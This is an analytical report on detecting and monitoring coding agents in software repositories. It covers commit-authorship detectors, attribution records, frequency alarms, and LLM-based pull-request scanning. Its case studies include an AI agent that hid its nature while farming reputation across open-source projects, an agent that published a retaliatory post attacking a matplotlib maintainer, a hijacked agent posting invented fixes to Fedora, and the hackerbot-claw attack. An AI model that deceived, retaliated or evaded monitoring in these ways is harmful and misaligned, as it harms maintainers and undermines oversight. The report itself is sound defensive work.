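An outdated detector would not normally recover by itself. Versions trained on more recent commits also did badly in the same months, so the cause must be the commits from those months, not the detector's age. The researchers suggest that the "Initial plan" line may have become rarer in Copilot's messages for a time. The share of Copilot messages with the bulleted lists that squash merging produces fell and recovered over the same period. Anyone using the detector to estimate Copilot's activity might have reported a false decline in spring 2026.

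Claude Code's ROC AUC was steadier, staying between 0.67 and 0.78. But with the threshold fixed in June 2025, recall stayed at or below 9.1% in every later month. Precision rose from 2.8% to 32% because Claude Code's share of the tested commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%.

Training the detector on a longer history of commits helped it find Claude Code's commits but brought no clear benefit for Copilot's. The researchers compared the original detector with one trained on all commits through July 2026, using commits from August 2026. Among 1,000 commits, 108 by Claude Code and the rest by people, the original would find about 8 of Claude Code's and the retrained one about 20. Precision hardly changed, going from 32.0% to 31.2%. TF-IDF gained more, with its ROC AUC rising from 0.631 to 0.801, probably because it depends on particular words, which change over time.

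Retraining also requires recent agent commits with reliable labels. Those labels come from signatures, so a detector meant to replace signatures still depends on enough users leaving them on.

### Recording who made a commit when it is made

Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detectors can help decide which commits to review first but cannot replace a record of who made them. They want coding agents to write that record when they commit, in a form that survives later edits and squash merges, such as signed metadata. They also suggest that projects require disclosure and check for it automatically before merging.

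Squash merging is the main technical obstacle. It creates a new commit with a new ID, so a cryptographic signature on the original commits does not carry over. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a record lost during routine merging leaves a "confident but incomplete history". A reader would see a developer's name and have no reason to suspect anything was missing. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which examines security fixes, recommends that maintainers preserve an agent's attribution through squash merges. It also proposes a standard field for what the agent did, because a co-author line looks the same whether the agent wrote the fix or only edited the documentation.

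*Tracybot* (2026) describes a tool that records which lines came from an agent. It keeps this record in Git notes, which are short texts attached to a commit but stored outside it. If a developer later edits an agent's lines, the tool compares the old and new versions and still attributes the lines to the agent if the similarity is above 0.75. Renaming a variable in an agent's function, for example, would not change its attribution. However, adding, altering or deleting a note does not change the commit's ID, so the ID does not protect the attribution from tampering.

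Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work for the software company JFrog, make a more ambitious proposal in *Agentic process evidence*. For every commit, a program would produce a signed record of the agent sessions behind it, including the model, the tools, the responsible person and a link to each session's log. An automated gate could then refuse to release any commit without a valid record. They describe the design but report no results from using it.

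Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that even a signed record has limits. A valid signature is evidence that a particular program produced the record and that nobody has altered it since. It does not guarantee that the record is complete or true, and it cannot stop someone from deleting it. If a developer copies code from a chat window into a file, a program that monitors only the coding agent would record nothing. A gate that requires a record for agent commits would not help, because it could not identify the commit as one of them.

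An automated check for disclosure has the same gap. It can confirm that a co-author line is present, but it can't determine why one is missing. A project could require every commit to state whether an agent took part. Anyone leaving out an agent's involvement would then have to make a false statement, which might discourage some people, but the check still couldn't verify the statements.

How well recorded attribution works therefore depends on who controls the tools. A company can set attribution in the Claude Code settings it deploys to staff, limit which agents they use, and keep session logs. It could then build an agent's baseline from signed commits and treat unsigned ones as unknown rather than human. A public project that accepts changes from strangers has to rely mostly on what they choose to disclose.

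## Commit frequency when pull requests double

A company that knows exactly which commits its agents made still has to decide how many are normal, and that number can double within a year without anything going wrong. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company where this happened. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly average for January to April 2025. A frequency alarm, which warns when an account makes more changes than usual, would have had to allow for all of this growth.

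### How the company's counts doubled

He and colleagues combined the company's GitHub records with usage logs from its AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers removed bots, but by the end of the period about 90% of the pull requests from people's accounts carried the company's "created-by-ai" label.

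To separate the effect of AI from developers' habits and from company-wide changes, they compared each developer with their own past and with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same month. One version of their model is

$$\log(y_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\,\text{Adopted}_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of pull requests that developer $i$ opened in month $t$, $\alpha_i$ is the developer's usual level, and $\delta_t$ covers anything that affected everyone that month, such as a holiday. $\text{Adopted}$ is 1 in months when the developer used the tools and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is what the model leaves unexplained.

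The researchers' preferred estimate also accounts for how much AI-written code each developer had accumulated. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached 1.46 times its earlier level at April 2026 usage levels. They are more confident of the effect's direction than of its size, because developers chose when to start.

For monitoring, the timing of the increase matters more than its cause. The announcement barely changed the counts. Each developer's counts began to grow when they first used the tools and kept growing for months. In a month-by-month version of the analysis, counts were 1.51 times the earlier level after three months and 1.99 times after nine. A monitoring team therefore could not have replaced the old baseline with a new one on any single date.

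By the available measures, the extra pull requests were ordinary work. Their median size rose from 35 to 61 changed lines, so developers weren't meeting the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and the share of pull requests that undo earlier ones fell slightly. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues consider essentially flat, although the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. They warn that these measures miss defects and maintenance problems that emerge later, so their evidence is against a sudden drop in quality but doesn't rule out a gradual one.

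### Setting an alarm on daily commits

The simplest frequency alarm compares each account's commits per working day with a limit, which depends on the expected count, $\lambda$ (usually the account's past average), and on how far normal days stray from it. For that spread, the usual starting point is the Poisson model, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate. It gives the chance of exactly $k$ commits in a day as

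$$P(X = k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the team only has to estimate the mean. Suppose an account averages 20 commits a day, which is high given that developers at the company He and colleagues studied averaged fewer than six per active day in early 2025. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. An alarm threshold of 34 commits will be reached on 0.27% of normal days, or about one in 370. An organisation with 200 such accounts would get a false alarm roughly every two days.

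A daily limit is slow to catch a small, lasting increase. If a faulty agent raises the account's average from 20 to 27, only about 11% of days will reach the limit of 34. A seven-day moving average works better because random highs and lows partly cancel out. An alarm set to go off when this average reaches 25 would be false on about 0.24% of normal days, slightly fewer than with the daily limit. After a full week at the higher rate, the average would reach 25 about 85% of the time. However, a loop that starts on Monday may not raise the average enough to set off the alarm until later in the week. A team that accepts the false alarms from both limits can use the daily one to catch sudden bursts and the seven-day one to catch lasting increases.

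### Bursts and growth

Real commits are not independent. Developers may commit five times in an hour and then nothing for two days. Qarkaxhija, Capraro and colleagues (2025), in *Bursts and Triggers*, measured this in 51 open-source projects with a burstiness coefficient,

$$B = \frac{\sigma - \mu}{\sigma + \mu}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the time between commits. It is about 0 for a Poisson process and close to 1 for extreme bursts. For individual developers it was 0.39, compared with 0.13 when the researchers shuffled the commit times within each project.

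A coefficient of 0.39 means that $\sigma$ is about 2.3 times $\mu$. If the gaps were independent, the variance of the number of commits over a long period would be about $2.3^2$, or 5.2, times its mean. This is only a rough guide to daily counts, because a day is a short period and an agent may be more or less bursty than a person, but it suggests that a variance five times the mean is realistic.

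With a mean of 20 and a variance of 100, the standard deviation is 10, and a bell curve puts about 9% of normal days at or above the limit of 34 commits. The *negative binomial* distribution, which allows a count's variance to exceed its mean, gives nearly 10%. *Using Personality Detection Tools for Software Engineering Research* (2021) found that this distribution fitted developers' commit counts much better than the Poisson did, although the counts were compared across people, not days. To bring false alarms back down to about 0.27% of normal days, the team would have to raise the limit from 34 to 58. On an average day, a runaway agent could then add 37 commits without triggering the alarm, compared with 13 before.

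Growth has an even larger effect. The table applies the original limit to an account whose average rises by a factor of 2.09, as the company's pull requests did.

| Normal behaviour | Mean | Variance | Days with 34 or more commits | False alarms a day from 200 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent commits | 20 | 20 | 0.27% | 0.5 |
| Bursty commits | 20 | 100 | 9–10% | 18–20 |
| Independent commits after growth | 41.8 | 41.8 | 90% | 180 |
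| Bursty commits after growth | 41.8 | 209 | 70% | 140 |

An alarm that goes off on 90% of normal days is useless. Bursts of activity lower that figure to 70%, but only because they leave more days unusually quiet.

False alarms increase less for accounts with low counts. Developers at the company opened an average of 1.4 pull requests per active day before the mandate and 2.5 in April 2026. Under the Poisson model, a limit of six would give false alarms on 0.3% of days at the old average and 4.2% at the new one. That is still about thirteen times as many false alarms, even though the average less than doubled.

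### Fewer people to check the alarms

Checking 180 false alarms a day would take 30 hours at ten minutes each. Those qualified to check them are mostly the developers who already review pull requests, and they had less time than before. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because more developers were active and each opened more. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each roughly doubled.

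The company coped mainly by automating more of its code review. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Much of the remaining human review consisted of approvals without comment, which stayed at around half of pull requests, while reviews with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in projects from 224 organisations, where human review declined as signs of automation increased. Among the contributors it calls "fleet operators", the share of merged pull requests that another person had reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In repositories that were active throughout, the share fell to 40%.

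A frequency alarm could help direct this scarce attention, but only if it is right often enough. Holding every flagged pull request for careful human review would also be slow. At the company in 2026, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests that received a commented review took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge.

### Harmless spikes

A commit count can jump when the amount of work has not changed, often because of squash merging. Copilot's pull requests averaged 3.8 commits in Popescu and colleagues' data, so if a team that counts commits on the main branch stops squashing, its count for the same work nearly quadruples. Counting commits when agents push them, before any merge, avoids this problem but does not help with tools that commit automatically, such as the coding platform Replit. Khosravani and Mockus found 385,668 commits with Replit's standard message in their data for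 December 2024.

Batch jobs cause brief spikes in commits. An agent that updates one library in forty repositories makes at least forty commits within minutes, perhaps at 3 a.m. If the job runs on the first Monday of each month, the alarm's baseline for that day can come from earlier first Mondays. A one-off job has no earlier runs to compare against, so it needs an entry in a calendar that the person checking the alarm can see.

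Developers can also run several agents at once. Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* describes one agent fixing a bug while another builds a feature and a third checks existing code. If three agents each make 20 commits a day under a developer's name, the account's daily total is 60, although no agent is doing anything unusual. The problem is larger for shared bot accounts, whose totals depend on how many people are using them that day. Conversely, a developer who uses different email addresses on two computers may look like two people, each with half the activity.

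If the team keeps session logs, it can count commits per session as well as per account. Sixty commits would then stand out if they came from one session, but not if they came from three.

Commit times also shift. He and colleagues classified activity as off-hours if it fell more than five hours from the developer's own typical working time in 2024. The off-hours share of activity rose from 7% to 11%, and the average number of weekend days with activity doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 a month. An alarm meant to catch someone using a stolen credential at night would therefore have gone off more often as developers adopted AI.

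### Fixed, rolling and peer baselines

A fixed baseline keeps using the average from one past period. It is the best choice for noticing gradual change, but it goes out of date quickly. According to the Tom's Hardware article *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*, commits on GitHub rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August and 7.4 billion in September. Few individual accounts will have grown that fast, since part of the increase comes from new projects. But a company that set its limits in spring could have found them badly outdated by autumn.

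Tom's Hardware reports that commits grew sixfold in a year while merged pull requests grew fourfold, so a fixed limit on merged pull requests would have become outdated more slowly than one on commits.

A rolling baseline uses a recent period, such as the last 28 days. If an account's average rises steadily by a factor of 2.09 over nine months, the 28-day average stays only about 4% below the current level. Under the Poisson model with a mean of 20, false alarms would rise from 0.27% of days to about 0.5%, which most teams could accept.

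However, a rolling 28-day baseline would absorb a fault that grew gradually. If an agent opens a few duplicate fixes in the first week and slightly more each week after that, each day looks much like the previous month, and the alarm may stay silent even after duplicates make up half the account's work. A sudden fault triggers the alarm at first, but if nobody fixes it, the baseline fully reflects it after 28 days. Leaving flagged days out of the average prevents this, but it also stops the baseline from adjusting to a legitimate sudden increase.

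A single extreme day also distorts the average, though it would hardly change a rolling median. One batch job with 500 commits raises the 28-day average from 20 to 37 and the matching limit from 34 to about 56, so for the next four weeks the alarm misses spikes it would otherwise have caught.

Khosravani and Mockus give an example of activity that rose and then fell. In four established projects that adopted the coding agent OpenHands, commits went from 151 in the six months before adoption to 752 in the five months after. They call this a step change but caution that it does not estimate the agent's effect, because their data on recent commits are incomplete and they did not correct for other influences. The monthly totals after adoption were 387, 171, 148, 39 and 7, so most of the increase came in the first month. Two of the projects went from over a hundred commits that month to one or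 none the next. A rolling baseline would have been too low in the first month and too high in the following ones.

A peer-group baseline compares an account with similar accounts in the same period. The model that He and colleagues used suggests a way to combine this with the account's own history, although they built it to estimate the effect of AI and did not test it as an alarm. The expected count is the account's usual level multiplied by the growth among its peers:

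$$\lambda_{it} = e^{\alpha_i + \delta_t}$$

If an account usually makes 20 commits a day and its peers are making 60% more than before, the expected count rises to 32 and the Poisson limit to 49. A company-wide increase then causes few alarms, while an account that doubles on its own still stands out.

The comparison should use growth in pull requests rather than raw totals. Developers at the company who adopted AI early were already opening more pull requests than their colleagues before they adopted it, by nearly two standard deviations, so an alarm that compared totals would have flagged them for their usual output.

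Growth also varies between groups. After adopting AI, managers opened about 86% more pull requests, and junior engineers ("individual contributors" in the company's job levels) opened about 27% more. The increase was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was too small to distinguish from chance. A manager who starts coding again with an agent's help could look like a compromised account if compared with the wrong peer group.

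Sorting accounts by whether they use AI would help, but the records are unreliable. Of the 113 developers at the company with no recorded use of Cursor or Claude Code, 36 had opened at least one pull request with the AI label. Outsiders have less information. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimated from files and commits that between 22% and 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. A peer group that mixed adopters with other projects would be a poor one, because their commit rates can differ widely. GitHub's annual report, summarised in @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), found that new repositories with instruction or settings files for agents had eight times as many commits on average as those without.

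| Baseline | Harmless doubling over nine months | Sudden loop in one agent | Slow fault in one agent | Sudden fault in every agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | False alarms on most days by the end | Detected | Detected eventually | Detected |
| Rolling, 28 days | Few false alarms | Detected at first, then absorbed | Probably missed | Detected at first, then absorbed |
| Own history and peers | Few false alarms if peers grow equally | Detected | Detected eventually | Probably missed |

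The entries apply only if the fault noticeably changes the number of commits. No baseline would catch someone using a stolen credential to add three commits to a day of 20. The last column matters when a company runs the same model everywhere, because a bad update raises every account's count at once and the rise looks like growth in the peer comparison. A company-wide total with a fixed baseline would catch that case, and a single alarm on that total takes little work to check.

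### Shares of commits instead of counts

When volume rises or falls for harmless reasons, the share of code changes with a worrying property may remain stable. For example, Help Net Security's *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* reports that the number of public pushes (uploads of one or more commits) that GitHub screened rose 2.84 times between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026. The number containing credentials, such as passwords and access keys, rose 2.59 times. GitHub found no statistically detectable trend in the share of pushes containing credentials.

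The share suggests that developers and their agents leaked at about the same rate while pushing far more often, though the count of leaks alone could make them look much more careless. The figures cover only credentials in formats that GitHub's scanner recognises. They also combine all public accounts, so improvement elsewhere could hide a careless new agent.

The same approach works for one account. Suppose one push in 200 normally triggers a credential warning and the account makes 400 pushes a month, so the team expects two warnings. A limit of eight warnings would give a false alarm in 0.1% of months. If pushes then rise by a factor of 2.09, to 836, the expected number of warnings is 4.2, and the old limit gives a false alarm in 6% of months. A limit based on the share of pushes that trigger a warning adjusts for the increase. Twelve warnings in 836 pushes would still stand out, since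 the chance of at least that many at the normal rate is about 0.13%.

The company's pull requests show the same difference between counts and shares. At April 2026 levels of AI usage, He and colleagues' model predicts 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer overall and 1.4 times as many that undo earlier work. The share that undo earlier work therefore fell, but an alarm on the number of such pull requests would have suggested that quality was getting worse.

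He and colleagues point out that growing volume can dilute such a share. If an agent produces hundreds of trivial changes that nobody needs to undo, the share of reverts falls even if its important changes fail as often as before. Calculating the share separately for each kind of change, such as features and bug fixes, can reduce this problem. Shares also don't reveal a runaway loop that repeats ordinary commits, because everything grows in proportion. Nor do they measure the resulting work. With 2.59 times as many leaks, there are 2.59 times as many credentials to replace, and GitHub puts the average time to revoke one by hand at around 40 days.

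### No published test of frequency alarms on agents

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether commit frequency can reveal a coding agent that is malfunctioning, hijacked or acting outside its task. He et al. measured how volume changes in normal use, which gives some idea of the false alarms to expect. Estimating recall would require records from agents with known faults and normal records from the same accounts.

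The closest thing to support is expert opinion. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which considers how outsiders might detect an AI system that has escaped human control, reports from interviews that agents running around the clock depart from human schedules. A software engineer interviewed for it thought it was a mistake to look for technical differences between agents and people, because they increasingly use the same accounts and devices.

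Individual incidents, such as an account opening a burst of pull requests, can show that frequency sometimes draws attention, but they don't provide a false-positive rate. A company could get better evidence by applying several frequency limits to its past year's commits, counting the alarms, and checking how many known faults each limit would have caught. It could also make an agent loop in a test repository and measure how long each alarm takes to go off. This would test only the detection of loops, not of hijacked agents, which may commit no more often than usual.

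## Two contributor accounts, one fast and one slow

In two cases from public projects, how fast an account contributed was a poor guide to whether it did harm. In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself Kai Gritun opened pull requests fast enough to set off most frequency alarms, but its code did no known harm. The account that added the XZ Utils backdoor had contributed at an ordinary pace for more than two years beforehand.

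### 103 pull requests in 95 repositories

Kai Gritun's GitHub account dates from 1 February 2026. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), the account soon opened 103 pull requests across 95 repositories, and 22 of the projects accepted a total of 23 commits. Its targets included widely used tools for JavaScript and cloud software, such as Nx and Cloudflare's workers-sdk. The profile did not mention that Kai Gritun was an AI.

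An AI agent emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB. It introduced itself as autonomous, cited its merged pull requests and offered to fix open issues. Lawson works for the security company Socket, which made the case public in *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*.

TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports that the pull requests came within two weeks. That is about seven a day, or 220 a month, five times the average for developers at the company whose output doubled. An alarm on the account's total would have gone off within days, but no project could have raised it from its own records. The account opened only eight more pull requests than there were repositories, so at least 87 of the 95 repositories received exactly one.

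The trust rules in Anomalicious would not have singled out the account either. Any author's first commit to a project breaks four of the seven rules, so the same change from a developer with a ten-year-old account would have got the same score.

### Reputation built at speed

Socket calls this "reputation farming". Building a good record used to take years, which the company argues gave projects some protection. An agent can now collect merges in well-known projects within weeks, and its operator could turn that record into influence or money. Socket did not claim that Kai Gritun had malicious instructions, and a search for customers would explain most of what the account did. It advertised paid help with OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents, and TechNadu reports that it cited its merged pull requests as proof of competence when asking maintainers for paid work.

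Socket sells tools that check pull requests and dependencies, so it benefits if maintainers worry more about both. Its counts deserve more confidence than its forecast because they describe public activity that others could check. Kai Gritun's reputation was also shallow, because its 23 commits were spread across 22 projects and only one project can have accepted more than one. The XZ Utils account wrote almost 500 commits for a single project. At 23 commits a fortnight, Kai Gritun would have needed about ten months to match that, and if it had kept spreading its commits so widely, hardly any maintainers would have known it well enough to give it control of their project.

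Maintainers have good reason to judge a change without asking who or what wrote it. They can read a diff and run the tests, but often cannot find out who is behind an account. Kai Gritun's accepted changes had passed human review, and Socket conceded that open source "got improvements". Eugene Neelou of the security company Wallarm argued in CSO Online that, rather than ban AI contributors, projects should automatically verify where a change came from and whether it complies with their rules.

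This argument works for one change at a time, but it is weaker once a project rewards good changes with lighter review or the right to merge, because maintainers are then trusting changes they haven't seen. A project can avoid this by accepting a stranger's fix and reviewing the next one just as carefully, but volunteers have little time for careful review. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), James Ranson, who maintains the Trickster project, says that he and others are praying not to become the next target.

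### More than two years in XZ Utils

The dates below come from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), except for the creation of the account, which Nealon dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Someone creates the GitHub account JiaT75 |
| 29 October 2021 | "Jia Tan" sends a first, harmless patch to the XZ mailing list |
| 7 February 2022 | The maintainer, Lasse Collin, merges the first commit |
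| April to June 2022 | Unknown correspondents complain about slow progress and press Collin to hand over to a new maintainer |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan merges a batch of commits directly into the project |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan builds a first release |
| 23 February 2024 | Jia Tan merges the backdoor |
| 28 March 2024 | Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovers it and alerts Linux distributors |

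Nealon's figures imply about 496 commits over roughly 26 months, or four to five a week. An alarm on commit frequency set low enough to catch that rate would also flag many ordinary volunteers. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) found malicious code in only eight commits, all from 2024. Most of the lines the account changed were in documentation and translations. The attack came during a busy period for the project, so a burst of commits would not have seemed unusual.

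The project's email offered better clues. Przymus and Durieux counted eight new people on the mailing list during 2022, six of whom were never active again. Only 29 people had been active there before. According to the timeline, the people pressing Collin were probably fakes. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF OpenJS alert for social engineering takeovers of open source projects* lists similar warning signs, including newcomers who ask to become maintainers and strangers who vouch for them. A monitor that reads only commits would miss these signs.

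Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported finding the backdoor after remote logins on a development version of Debian Linux used too much processing power and took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. At first he suspected Debian's own package. The anomaly he noticed was in running software, not in commits. Login times on one computer probably vary much less than a volunteer's commits, so an extra half second was easier to notice.

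### How the usual measures rank the two accounts

| Measure | Kai Gritun, February 2026 | JiaT75, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency within one project | Ordinary: usually one pull request | Ordinary: four to five commits a week |
| Frequency across projects | Very high: about seven pull requests a day | Unremarkable: *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts just over 500 patches in all |
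| Account age | Suspicious: under two weeks | Reassuring: three years |
| Record in the project | None in most cases | Excellent: 17.4% of all commits, and several releases |
| Known harm | None | A backdoor in a released version |

On every measure that separates the two accounts, the harmless one looks worse.

Nealon's search for people who quickly began merging their own pull requests did return JiaT75. The account first did this in December 2022, fourteen months before the backdoor, so a similar search could have given an early warning. But JiaT75 had taken ten months to reach that point, while two of the three innocent people in the results had taken two months and seven months. Anyone following up the result would also have found a good explanation, since Collin had written in June 2022 that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

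A frequency alarm won't catch an attacker who is willing to wait. The person or group behind JiaT75 worked for more than two years to gain trust, which few attackers would do. Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make such campaigns easier, because they can produce believable contributions with little effort. If so, a slow agent is a more serious worry than a fast one like Kai Gritun. They suggest crediting automated changes to the tool, so that no person earns trust from them. This only works if someone discloses the tool, and there was no such disclosure on Kai Gritun's profile.

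A stolen account also keeps its age and record. In May 2026 Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux system Fedora, found that an existing contributor's account was closing bugs and posting invented fixes, apparently under an AI agent's control. The owner said his credentials had been compromised, according to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*, and some bad code got into Fedora's installer. Linuxiac's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* reports that developers reverted the patches. Williamson read through the account's bug reports and found the results "erratic", a problem of quality that he could not have detected from the account's age or how often it was active.

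### The matplotlib agent's blog post

Another agent caused trouble in February 2026 after opening a pull request in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) describes the proposal as a minor speed improvement that addressed an issue marked as suitable for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, closed it because the project was not accepting AI submissions. The agent then apparently searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and published a blog post attacking him. It linked to the post from the pull request and commented, "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

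A commit detector would find little to flag in a small change that speeds up a library. The harmful act was a post on another website, and a monitor that also read GitHub comments would have found the link to it only after the post was public. When The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* covered the aftermath, the account was still active on GitHub and nobody had admitted to running it.

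The episode also weakens the case for the agent's slogan. A project that accepts a contribution has to deal with the contributor in review, during disagreements and when the code breaks. Maintainers have a fair reason to care who is responsible for an agent, given how it behaves after a rejection.

### Who can see activity across projects

A maintainer can open a contributor's public profile and see their work in other projects, but few will do so for every small fix. Researchers can search public activity in bulk, but GitHub restricts how much data anyone can request per hour, which is partly why Nealon studied only 20 repositories. GitHub itself can monitor every account's activity in real time, including in private repositories.

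GitHub first responded with limits that apply to each repository separately. Mitchell (2026), in *GitHub adds moderation tools for open source maintainers*, reported in early May that the company would introduce contribution limits later that month. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that a project can now cap the number of pull requests an outsider has open at once. A cap of one would have delayed at most eight of Kai Gritun's 103 pull requests, because the other 95 were each the first in their repository. GitHub acknowledges that the cap "does nothing" when someone opens pull requests across hundreds of repositories, and is exploring controls that would cover this.

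The company also plans to let contributors bypass the cap automatically if they have an older account, belong to the organisation or have already had a pull request merged in the repository. Each merge would then make an account's next pull requests to that project easier, which is the kind of advantage Socket worries about.

A platform-wide alarm would also catch people who are simply productive. *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026) is a maintainer's account of reviewing and merging AI-assisted changes to 20 Perl repositories at a rate of about 27 pull requests a day, nearly four times Kai Gritun's. Counting the repositories each account contributes to would separate the two better, since the Perl work averaged 29 pull requests per repository and Kai Gritun's averaged barely one. But that measure would also flag a volunteer who sends a hundred projects a fix for the same security flaw.

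### The cost of suspecting people

Even an alarm that rarely goes off would flag many people on a platform as large as GitHub. Nealon's search for early self-merging returned 4 of the 1,996 people who had opened pull requests. At that rate, it would return about 2,000 people for every million contributors, and Mitchell puts the number of developers on GitHub at more than 180 million. Nearly all of those flagged would presumably be innocent.

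Clearing those people requires personal information. Nealon helped rule out several innocent contributors by checking their employers or email domains. Someone who contributes under a pseudonym from a private address would be harder to clear, and Nealon points out that people have legitimate reasons to contribute this way. To study the XZ case, Przymus and Durieux looked up 62 email addresses in a database of leaked accounts. That seems proportionate after a serious attack, but it would be intrusive as a routine check on volunteers.

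Innocent people came under suspicion in the XZ case even though the culprit was fairly obvious. Defected's *The XZ Utils backdoor*, which demonstrates an investigation tool on the case, warns that early false alarms pointed to Collin and another innocent developer. GitHub suspended Collin's account along with JiaT75's and restored it five days later, on 2 April. Collin was the person best placed to clean up the project, and he eventually had to check almost three years of commits.

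A milder response would make such mistakes less harmful. GitHub could display a line such as "103 pull requests in 95 repositories since 1 February" beside a new pull request and leave the decision to a maintainer who can read the diff. Some maintainers would probably reject good work because of the count, but it would use only public activity and nobody would lose an account.

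## Datadog's pull request scanner and the hackerbot-claw attack

Reading the diff is the surest way to find out whether an odd pull request is harmful, but a large company receives too many pull requests for people to check each one for attacks. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, uses a language model to do this. Its scanner, BewAIre, evaluates the content and context of each change instead of measuring how far the change deviates from a baseline. On 27 February 2026, an AI agent calling itself hackerbot-claw attacked one of the repositories BewAIre covers. BewAIre raised an alert 33 seconds after the agent opened its first pull request, but the agent's command had already run.

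### From pull request to verdict

Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues report in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* that Datadog's repositories receive nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. Datadog's scanner, BewAIre, extracts the diff from each one and adds metadata such as the author and the type of repository. A language model then labels the change benign or malicious and gives its reasons. If the label is malicious, the security team gets an alert. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper describe a later version that also covers pushes and uses two model stages. The company's incident response team examines the alerts and decides which to treat as incidents.

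Lamb and colleagues describe BewAIre's input as merged pull requests in one place and opened pull requests in another. This matters because a scanner that runs only after a merge can only help with the clean-up. By February 2026, at least, BewAIre was raising alerts on pull requests that were still open.

The model was worse at judging very large changes, so the software splits a large diff into pieces, preferably between files and otherwise between lines. The model judges each piece, and the most severe verdict applies to the whole pull request, so the security team gets an alert even if only one piece looks malicious.

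Scanning a pull request in pieces makes it harder to hide a few bad lines in a large harmless change, but it also increases false alarms. If each piece had an independent 0.03% chance of a false flag, a pull request split into seven pieces would have about a 0.2% chance of at least one. A piece may also look harmless without the rest, for example if one file collects passwords and another sends them away.

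In *MalTotal*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to detect malicious repositories and found that both too much and too little context caused errors. In a pilot study, the model missed 16.3% of malicious JavaScript projects when given all their code at once, excluding projects too large to process, but only 2.0% when given just the relevant code, which the researchers had selected by hand. But when their software cut functions down to the lines that seemed relevant, the detector's F1-score fell from 0.942 to 0.865.

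One of Datadog's examples shows that a change's content can reveal an attack even when the change comes from a trusted account. In March 2025 an attacker used a bot's stolen credential to add code to tj-actions/changed-files, a tool that other projects run in their automated jobs. The code printed passwords and keys into the jobs' logs, and the attacker disguised the commit as the work of another bot. When Datadog ran BewAIre on this commit, BewAIre classified it as "malicious" for reasons that included concealed code that read secrets from memory, a misleading commit message and a missing signature.

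### Three false alarms a week instead of a thousand

BewAIre's early prototype had a false-positive rate of over 10%. At Datadog's volume, that would mean about 1,000 false alarms a week, or 167 hours of checking at ten minutes each. Lamb and colleagues report that six months of tuning brought the rate below 0.03%. If that rate holds for all of Datadog's pull requests, the security team gets about three false alarms a week and needs half an hour to check them.

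Much of the tuning relied on labelled data. No public collection of malicious pull requests existed, so the team built its own dataset of real attacks, simulated attacks written by people and language models, and harmless changes, including some that look risky. The team adds new examples every week. Datadog's penetration testers also tried to fool the scanner.

The team then ran BewAIre in *shadow mode* for several months, meaning that it judged real pull requests while developers worked as usual. Security staff marked each alert as true or false, and the team used their answers to adjust the model's instructions. This measures false alarms well because the test uses the same kind of pull requests that the scanner will face later. It reveals much less about missed attacks, since staff examined the alerts and not the thousands of changes that the model had called benign. Datadog's *AI-Enhanced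 Static Code Analysis* explains that customers can search the benign verdicts too, so a team could check a random sample of them. But attacks are presumably so rare that a sample of a thousand would probably contain none.

The team also reduced false alarms by listing known ones in the model's instructions and excluding patterns it considered safe, such as demonstration environments and certain tests of encrypted connections. Each exclusion removes a recurring false alarm but may also cause the scanner to miss a real attack. A false-positive rate measured with these exclusions therefore needs to be reported alongside recall measured the same way.

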